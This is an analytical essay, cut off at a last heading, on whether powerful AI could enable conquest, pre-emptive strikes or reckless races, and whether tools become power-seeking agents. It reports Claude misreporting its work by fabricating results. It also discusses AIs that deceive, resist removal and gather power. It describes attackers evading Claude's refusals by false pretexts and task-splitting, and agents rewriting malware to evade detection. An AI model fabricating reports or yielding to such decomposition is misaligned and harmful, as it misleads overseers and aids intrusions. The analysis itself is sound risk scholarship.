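In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if setting off a nuclear explosion had taken only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or rid the world of glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

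Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal plans, and no global body can reliably solve problems that involve nations' vital interests. People's motives also vary widely, so that many pursue money and power, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident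 that it is false.

He calls the case of easy nuclear weapons a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In the formula, N is huge and s is high, so even a tiny p is enough.

Powerful AI might create a vulnerability of this kind by helping people make weapons, but conquest fits the hypothesis less well. Thousands of people could each have the means to destroy a city, but not to subdue all the others. If everyone has similar AI, s can be high for many owners only if whoever strikes first can disable the rest. A conqueror also has to stay in control afterwards and will usually want to survive, so threats of retaliation might deter someone who hopes to rule, even though they would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

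### What people have told AI to do

ChaosGPT appeared soon after GPT-4 in 2023, which is evidence that attempts come quickly once many people have access. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the project first had to bypass the model's safety filters. It also told the agent to "attain immortality". It was hopeless as an attempt at conquest and is now of historical interest.

Two years later, a much more capable group used AI for spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Copies of Claude did 80–90%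 of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators claimed to be testing defences for cybersecurity firms that employed them, and they split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. Copy after copy accepted the work, as one would expect when copies share the same weakness. A copy could do one of these jobs without wanting power or knowing what the job was for. But Anthropic found that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

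GTG-1002 fell far short of conquest. It apparently gave other teams its access to some networks, but a victim that discovers an intruder can change its passwords and rebuild its systems. GTG-1002 also got into only a few of its thirty targets, which is a good result for a spy, but a conqueror would still have to fight the rest.

By September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One group, GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals Anthropic suspects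 of belonging to ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data for ransom, claimed they could control the current in home electric-car chargers.

These operators wanted secrets or money. Other cases Anthropic describes are more relevant because they involve systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Such systems can make a government's control harder to reverse, but they help it keep power it already has rather than gain more.

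More recently, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called ARTEX to enter the networks of several US agencies, including sensitive ones that the CIA and FBI use. It adds that Beijing denies such accusations. If the suspicion is correct, the targets were as important as any so far, but breaking into a government's networks is very different from taking over the government.

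Attacks that use AI are becoming common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 incidents since January 2023 in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. Of these, 177 are from 2026, up to 17 November. AI only assisted a person in 197 incidents and ran the attack on its own in 25. The database counts published reports, so part of the rise may be due to greater attention. It can't be used to estimate p, because spying and theft are different aims from conquest and nobody knows how many owners considered an attack and decided against it.

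### Would the ambitious get far?

The numbers argument matters less if the people who want to rule are mostly weak. A lone extremist with an AI subscription has far less power than the head of a large AI project. AI has narrowed this gap in one respect. The FBI warned in November 2026 that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, as ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports. But someone who can use AI to harm an unprepared company may still be too weak to defeat a government or a project with better AI, since smaller projects lag behind the largest.

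The companies that sell access to AI can also refuse requests and watch for misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It also caught the hacking group GTG-1002, but only after the group had broken into several organisations. Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached and banning accounts as it found them. That delay is tolerable when the worst result is stolen data, but the same response would come too late against an attack that gave somebody lasting control within a day.

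Monitoring also fails when the provider doesn't know who the user is. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but it can't cut off people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run it privately. Google's investigators found a server on which an attacker had connected several leading models and some local ones, which run on the user's own machines, to a program that wrote and launched attacks with no person involved. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google thinks such tools still "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to catch.

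The unilateralist's curse also applies to publishing a model. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that releases an AI with biological skills because it expects to save lives, although most other teams think the risk of bioweapons is too great. The least cautious team decides for everyone, and it cannot take the decision back. The same problem arose with ARTEX, a program that directs a language model. Its author withdrew it on 8 October 2026, but copies and a paid edition were still in use weeks later, as YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports.

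Thieves could steal a model that its developer never meant to publish. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation. At that level a company can withstand ordinary attacks but probably not the most capable state spies. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that whoever stole a model could run it without the developer's safeguards. The rating is uncertain because Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, and Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had not had access to its systems. The reports describe a weakness rather than a known theft. The most likely thieves are states, so theft might add only a few powerful owners, whereas open release adds many weaker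 ones.

Another objection is that every state already contains people who would like to rule it, and hardly any succeed, partly because they need thousands of soldiers, officials and police officers to obey them, any of whom may refuse. AI could weaken this protection. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it could let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without enlisting millions of citizens. But AI would first have to do the work of those soldiers and officials, which is much harder than breaking into their email. Until it can, anyone who wants to seize a state from inside will still need those people to obey.

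These obstacles least affect the owners who run the leading projects. These owners have the most capable AI and set the rules for what it will refuse. They also control the monitoring, as OpenAI did when it ran its models with reduced safeguards in July. They can give orders in private without outside approval, although employees might object or tell the authorities. N is closer to 5 than to 500 for this group, so the risk depends less on how many people have access to AI than on the character of a few leaders and who can overrule them.

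## Would a project that wants only to be safe strike first?

Even leaders who don't want to rule anyone might attack a rival because they fear that it will otherwise attack them, or that it will soon be strong enough to dictate terms.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions alarm the other, is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look alike. Researchers disagree about whether AI will favour attackers, but the preparations may well look alike. A data centre used to design medicines can be switched to searching for weaknesses in a rival's networks, and people who defend computers have to study how to break into them.

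AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead. One might even enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its systems, so both would expect to win.

### Why a promise may not help

A state that is gaining strength could try to reassure its rival by promising not to take advantage of that strength later. James Fearon, another political scientist, explained in 1995 why this may fail. War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting. But the rising state cannot make its promise credible, because nobody will be able to enforce it once that state is stronger. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

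Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. The established power would win a war today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 0.6 to it. In ten years its chance of winning will be only 0.3, and fighting will be worth 0.2. The rising power could offer it a permanent share of 0.65, which would leave both better off than a war today. But in ten years the rising power could cut that share to just over 0.2, and the established power would have to accept. If the established power cares mostly about the long run, it will fight now. Fearon stressed that this can happen even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

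AI could make this problem worse if it shifted power quickly. A state that expects a rival to overtake it over thirty years can adapt, find allies or bargain again, but it may not have time if AI starts to speed up its own improvement. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might instead help states make binding commitments.

The problem is most serious between states because no court or police force stands above them. A company that expects sabotage from a competitor in the same country can go to the authorities, and the competitor knows it.

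A single strike might not make the attacker safe for long. Destroying a rival's data centres would set it back months or years, but its engineers would still know how to build AI, and they would rebuild with a stronger motive to attack. To prevent that, the attacker might take lasting control of the rival's chips, laboratories and perhaps its government.

### Strike or wait

A simple example shows how much fear it takes. Winning is worth 1 to a project, losing is worth 0, and lasting coexistence with its rival is worth v. A first strike succeeds with probability a and otherwise ends in defeat. If the project waits, the rival strikes with probability x, and the project loses everything. Striking is therefore worth a, and waiting is worth (1 − x)v. The project does better to strike when

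a > (1 − x)v, or equivalently when x > 1 − a/v.

If coexistence is worth 0.9 and a strike has a 60% chance of success, the project should strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above one third. That threshold rises to two thirds if a strike has only a 30% chance of success. A project that expects its chance of success to fall from 60% to 30% also knows that it has a better opportunity to strike now than it will have later.

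A project that wants only to be safe might value coexistence as highly as victory. Setting v at 1 to reflect this makes little difference. With a 60% chance of success, the limit on x rises only from 33% to 40%.

A much more important assumption is that the rival's strike always works, while the project's own strike may fail. If the rival's strike also succeeds only with probability a, and the project wins when that strike fails, waiting is worth (1 − x)v + x(1 − a). Unless strikes are very likely to succeed, the limits for v = 0.9 are then much higher.

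| Chance that a first strike succeeds (a) | Limit on x if the rival's strike always works | Limit on x if the rival's strike is as likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 67% | never worth striking |

Each side's fear also raises the other's. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of success and neither project knows what the other is like. There is a 20% chance that a project is ambitious and will strike whatever happens, a 25% chance that it is nervous and values coexistence at 0.7, and a 55% chance that it is calm and values coexistence at 0.9. If a rival's strike always works, a nervous project strikes once the chance that its rival will strike passes 14%. Ambitious projects alone put that chance at 20%, so nervous projects strike. This raises the chance to 45%, which is above the calm projects' limit of 33%, so they strike too, even though only one project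 in five is ambitious.

If a rival's strike is as likely to fail as one's own, the limit for nervous projects in the same mixture rises to 33%. That is more than 20%, so they wait, and so do the calm ones. A project that can survive an attack therefore has less to fear and gives its rival less reason to fear it. Backup data centres and well-protected systems are thus good for peace, provided that they don't also make it easier for their owner to attack.

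### Would states really attack?

The best-known argument that actors who want only to be safe might strike first comes from Katzke and Futerman (2025). *The Manhattan Trap* argues against the United States racing to build superintelligence before China does. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that if both are true, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, since a superintelligence able to defeat any military could also stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. They might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or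 even small nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman think a project could escape this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing and the project would not need to beat them. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Theft has a similar effect, since rivals who can steal the project's work can keep up without attacking it. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that were behind regularly turned to military conflict. But players do not put real cities at risk, so they may be more willing to fight than governments would be.

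Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, are less worried. They examined three scenarios in which states might be tempted to start a preventive war over AI that matches people at most tasks, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought an attack was more likely from a state that already had such AI and wanted to keep others from getting it than from a state that wanted to stop a rival from getting it first. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly could use its AI in the attack, while a state that strikes early has to risk war based on a forecast.

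Leaders may not believe the forecast. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, says that many influential people in China appear to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But it also predicts that China will follow American projects closely, so a breakthrough there may end these doubts. The newsletter Import AI inferred from RAND's work on preventive attack that explaining powerful AI to leaders might make war more likely.

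Even convinced leaders might see no way to carry out the attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which criticises a proposal for deterrence by sabotage, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that neither would have reliable enough intelligence or an obvious point at which to strike. In the strike-or-wait example, these obstacles make *a* low. Fearon himself doubts that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, his chapter in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do so. If he is right, the shift in power may be too small to create the commitment problem he described.

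States with nuclear weapons have fought each other only in limited clashes, such as those between India and Pakistan. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI quickly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

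War is also less likely if the rivals are not racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they cite research that traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people connected with the United States. They warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. In the strike-or-wait example, each side acts on the probability it believes, which a false rumour can raise as easily as a real threat.

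### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It expected the Soviet Union to build them too and did not trust Soviet promises, so it faced a commitment problem much like Fearon's. Some people wanted to act while the monopoly lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the atomic facilities of any country outside its alliances before they became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

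The government never adopted such a policy, partly because an attack would probably have failed. The United States had only about fifty bombs in the middle of 1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities and estimated that it would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into western Europe. The danger also seemed distant, because American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb in 1953. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came as a surprise.

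Officials also had moral and political reasons not to strike first. In April 1950, a few months after the monopoly ended, the policy paper NSC-68 considered preventive war again. It rejected the idea because an attack would not make the Soviet Union give in and because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September, President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

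The example shows that a state can hold back while a dangerous rival catches up, even though Burdette and Demelash consider that situation the more likely cause of an attack. But the restraint depended partly on how little fifty bombs could achieve. A project with far better AI than its rivals might be much more likely to succeed. The moral objection might also be weaker, since an attack that disabled data centres with software could kill few people or none, whereas the plans of the 1940s would have killed huge numbers.

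Waiting was also dangerous. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. War did not break out, but nobody in 1949 could have known that coexistence would last.

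### How fear affects safety

A frightened project is more likely to speed up than to attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how speeding up affects safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

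A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as it might if it expected the winner to conquer everyone.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a level of precautions s = µ/(en), or complete precautions if this is 1 or more. Teams therefore take fewer precautions as enmity or the number of teams increases. When µ is 2, differences in capability can outweigh any advantage from neglecting safety. For that value and an e of 1, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

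| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two racing teams cuts the risk of disaster from 33% to 19% if each knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% if each also knows the other's. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

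No team in this model attacks another, and the disaster is an accident with unsafe AI rather than a conquest. But fear of conquest can be dangerous even if nobody strikes, because it raises e. Openness can reassure rivals, but it can also add to the danger. Learning that a rival has no plans to attack lowers x, while learning that it is only slightly behind can make the leader more reckless.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

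People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is so dangerous to its own developer that the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

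With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back too. But Katzke and Futerman chose the figures only to illustrate the idea. If holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than 50%. If it were worth less than 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

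Others have made similar arguments without the arithmetic. Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, wrote in *Time* that year that the better comparison is a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone might get there by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints could break the ice for all. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the competition a suicide race because he expects both sides to lose control of the AI if either finishes. Both arguments depend on how likely the first powerful AI is to escape control, so a government that considers this risk small has no reason to accept them.

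*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the answer depends on such beliefs. In its model, two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are almost level and fear defeat more than loss of control, both race. If they consider loss of control bad enough, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and if they consider it worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it. Smaller gains for the winner make a pause easier to sustain. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But a RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds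 that adding shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Holden Karnofsky denies that the race is a coordination problem. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that too many of the people building AI do not want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may be willing to accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. If Anthropic stopped, he argued, its competitors would be delighted. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it, so he has a large financial interest in concluding that it should keep going. His description still fits some public statements, such as President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

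If Karnofsky is right, fear explains less of the race than the security dilemma suggests, since many of the projects racing are not afraid. A cautious project can try to reassure a frightened rival, but promising not to attack won't slow down a rival that races because it wants to win.

### Stopping everyone else

Some people who fear unsafe AI have concluded that a careful project would have to stop the careless ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Tallinn defended in 2011, made this argument in a 2022 essay. He thinks that AI powerful enough to kill everyone will be much easier to build than AI that is both powerful and safe. A careful project would gain little by building a safe AI if somebody else built a deadly one soon afterwards. It would have to use its AI for what he calls a pivotal act, one that prevents everyone else from building unsafe AI. To show how much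 power such an act would take, he gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, but he didn't mean it as a plan.

A project could strike first without wanting to govern anyone. But factories can make new chips, so the project would have to keep stopping people from building AI, perhaps for decades and against their will. That power comes close to conquest even if the project uses it for nothing else. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because the first project to act would probably be one that overestimated the danger from the others or its ability to control its own AI.

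The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Other projects would learn that a competitor planned to shut them down by force, and they would trust it less, share less and race harder. In the strike-or-wait example, a calm rival that fears a strike certain to succeed does best to attack first once it puts the chance of that strike at one in three. Critch argued that many people and institutions acting openly could achieve what a pivotal act is meant to achieve. For instance, a project might demonstrate the danger convincingly and leave governments to regulate AI.

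Yudkowsky could reply that governments may be too slow, and that a single careless project would be enough to kill everyone. But in a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an international agreement to halt advanced AI, with its members prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. This would still involve force, and attacking a nuclear-armed country that refused to join could start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. However, a government that knows the rules can avoid an attack by obeying them, while a project that suspects a competitor of planning a pivotal act can avoid one only by giving up building AI.

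## Does competition turn tools into agents and favour those that gather power?

Competition could raise the danger through small decisions that nobody regards as aggressive, as well as through deliberate uses of force, such as an owner ordering a conquest or a frightened project striking first. A company might stop checking its AI's plans because a competitor works faster without such checks. Others might then copy the fastest-growing company. Over the years, such decisions could replace tools with agents, and cautious projects with ones that gather power.

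### The proposal to keep AI a tool

Holden Karnofsky's idea of an AI that works like Google Maps came out of a phone call in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. When Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email, Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of code. It works out what the user wants, predicts the result of each possible action and reports the action with the best result, but does not carry it out.

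Tallinn pointed out that somebody could add a short "master" program to a tool that repeatedly gets the best next step from it and carries that step out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he expected people to be careful. He argued that nearly all software until then had advised its users, who let it act only when they were very confident that this was safe.

Tallinn thought rivalry would push groups towards building agents. One of the pressures he listed was to reduce the time their program spent waiting for a human, and the obvious way to do that is to let the program act. Karnofsky accepted the point but thought that even a greedy and unethical owner would keep the AI as a tool. He wrote that, in that position, he would get right down to taking control of the world, and the last thing he would want was an AI that changed itself beyond recognition and acted on its own.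 If he was right, ambition gives an owner a reason to keep a person in charge, but the owner could still use the tool to take control of the world.

By the end, they disagreed strongly. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as more than 99% confidence that the first AI to surpass people in general would be a tool of this kind, would have no side effects and would never help anyone build another kind. Karnofsky said this summary might be close enough for their purposes. Tallinn's own confidence in the same claim was below 10%, and probably below 1%.

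In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) used the idea to criticise the institute that Tallinn had been defending. He wrote that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. If programmers can separate this calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. The program would then have no aim of its own and no reason to trick its user.

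Some people had already told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of other teams. He answered that developers greedy enough to ignore ordinary caution would also ignore any theory of safe AI, because applying it would slow them down. He thought the world would instead need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His answer is a good argument about what the institute should have worked on, but it doesn't show that a race would leave AI as a tool.

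Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that Karnofsky had noticed only the software that deals with people. Computers move data around their memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders within millionths of a second. Designers leave people out of the decision when human advice takes too much time or money or adds too little, and Yudkowsky thought this happened more often than not.

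Yudkowsky also doubted that requiring a person's approval would offer much protection. If a program recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the sequence will produce a cure for cancer, its users may have no way to check the prediction. After a dozen such answers, they will simply be trusting the program. They could tell it to prefer plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing explanations for their effect on the reader. If its designers scored it only on results, a false explanation might score best. Yudkowsky didn't rule tools out, but he thought building a safe one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

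### Speed and learning

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the most detailed argument that agents will replace tools. Gwern argues that users want results more than excellent advice on how to get them. Agents supply results, so users will prefer them unless they are considerably worse than tools.

Gwern supports this with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a person's checks take half the time a trading firm needs to make a decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and the firm has to remove the person to go any faster than that.

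The pressure to drop human approval is weak while AI is slow and grows as AI gets faster, even if the approval itself takes no longer than before. If an operation took an hour of AI work followed by ten minutes of human work, figures like those from the 2025 spying campaign, removing the person would make it only 17% faster. If the AI became ten times as fast, removing the person would make the operation 2.7 times as fast. If the AI became sixty times as fast, removing the person would make it eleven times as fast.

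Speed is of little use if the AI makes serious mistakes, which is why the spies kept checking Claude's work. Chess suggests that human checking may help only for a time. According to Gwern, strong players who teamed up with chess programs at first chose most of the moves themselves, later picked among the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. But mistakes can take longer to show in diplomacy than in chess, so a government that lets AI run its diplomacy might not learn for years that it should have kept a person involved.

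Gwern's other argument is that acting makes a system learn better. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where red dots give way to blue ones. It needs roughly a thousand random dots to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line, but only about ten if it can choose where to look, because it can halve the remaining stretch each time. Real problems are rarely so simple, but choosing its own data generally helps a system learn. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and tried positions that never appeared in those records.

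He adds a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can beat the tool whenever acting helps. The proof covers performance but not safety. Unlike a tool, an agent that only answers questions could still act, so its owner has to trust it not to.

The learning argument is also weaker evidence than the speed argument that people will lose control. A developer can let a system act during training and then use it as an adviser. AlphaGo experimented inside a game, and in its famous matches a person placed its stones on the board. Gwern gives a good reason to train AI by letting it act, but whether anyone later lets it act without a person depends on speed, cost and trust.

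### Can the intelligence stay in the tool?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern. He agrees that people will build agents and find them useful, but he thinks most of the intelligence will come from large models that only predict. His example is GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He says 99.9% of the computing power that went into it was used to train a program to predict the next piece of text, and a small addition turned that program into a chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift, which lifts heavy loads for whoever drives it.

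Barak's figure probably no longer holds, because developers have since put far more computing power into training models by trial and error. Even if it did, it would undermine only Gwern's claim that intelligence depends on acting. It would strengthen the argument from competition in another respect, because if nearly all the work goes into building a predictor, anyone who has one can turn it into an agent with little extra work. Tallinn made the same point about his master program.

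In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the racing model, describes a different way for a tool to become an agent. Somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The most effective of those resources may be the AI itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan could be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead involve copying the software into another system, or getting people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

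A reader objected that telling the program to suggest a plan for some finite task and then stop would prevent this, just as Google Maps does not send a driver who asked for Tunbridge Wells to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that the program can still suggest a plan to make it an agent and then stop. He called his argument "somewhat weaker" than a similar one about other AI, and said that working out how far such toy examples apply to real systems would take much longer. The argument also works only if the owner accepts the plan. An owner without competitors can reject it without losing much, but one who is losing to a rival may not feel able to.

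### What people did with their tools

Karnofsky's prediction that people would let AI act only when they were very confident of its safety has fared badly. Somebody turned GPT-4 into ChaosGPT about a month after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI ran its agents with reduced safeguards in the July test. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, says companies build agents because they make business sense and users want them. It also argues that engineers can't keep AI docile just by wanting to, since training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

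Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude show that attackers have moved quickly from tools to agents. But in the public database of AI hacking, incidents in which AI merely assisted a person still outnumber those it ran on its own by about eight to one. Attackers are also unusual in not having to answer to regulators or customers when an agent goes wrong. Hospitals and banks do have to, so they have more reason to keep a person in charge.

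The same model now often serves as a tool for one user and an agent for another, so which one it is depends more on what the owner permits than on what the developer built. A project that sells only tools, or that builds the AI without goals that Yoshua Bengio proposes, would compete with projects that offer both tools and agents. Agents matter for conquest mainly because they reduce the number of people an attacker needs. An attacker with only a tool could get a plan for a thousand break-ins but would still need people to carry them out.

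### Selection among AIs

Agents may spread because they are more useful, which doesn't make them hungry for power. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour that trait too. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will use many AIs, which will differ in their goals, abilities and limits.
2. New AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what has worked.
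3. Some AIs will spread faster than others.
4. Competition will push people to adopt the most effective AIs and to oversee them less, so these differences in growth will shape AI more than its designers' intentions do.
5. AIs that deceive, protect themselves and gather power will often be more effective or harder to remove.
6. So the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an AI or its design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. Lions kill the cubs of rival males without planning to spread their own genes, but the behaviour persists because it does spread them.

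The first three steps (variation, inheritance and unequal growth) are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Many things that are not alive meet them, including web browsers, and AI plainly does too. But meeting them doesn't determine which traits will spread, which is the subject of steps 4 and 5.

Hendrycks's best support for step 5 is that limits on behaviour can make an AI less competitive. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes win where the first would lose. He also argues that managers are more likely to discontinue an AI that is easy to switch off than one built into their company's daily work. And an agent with more money and influence can usually do more for its owner, which gives the owner a reason to keep it.

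Hendrycks's evidence for step 4 is the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could inspect. Today's models learn from data, can do far more, and are much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance, and Hendrycks expects them to give up other kinds of safety in the same way. This history shows that buyers will accept AI nobody fully understands, but not that they will accept AI that resists them. Experiments in which models compete for customers test more directly how competition affects their behaviour.

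The example of web browsers fits his argument poorly. Microsoft used its power to protect Internet Explorer, which some websites required and users could not remove. This kept a poor product in use for years, but people eventually abandoned it because Chrome worked better, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on the technology behind Chrome. However, Microsoft could not force people to stay, and a state or an armed project might be able to.

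### How fast could power-gatherers take over?

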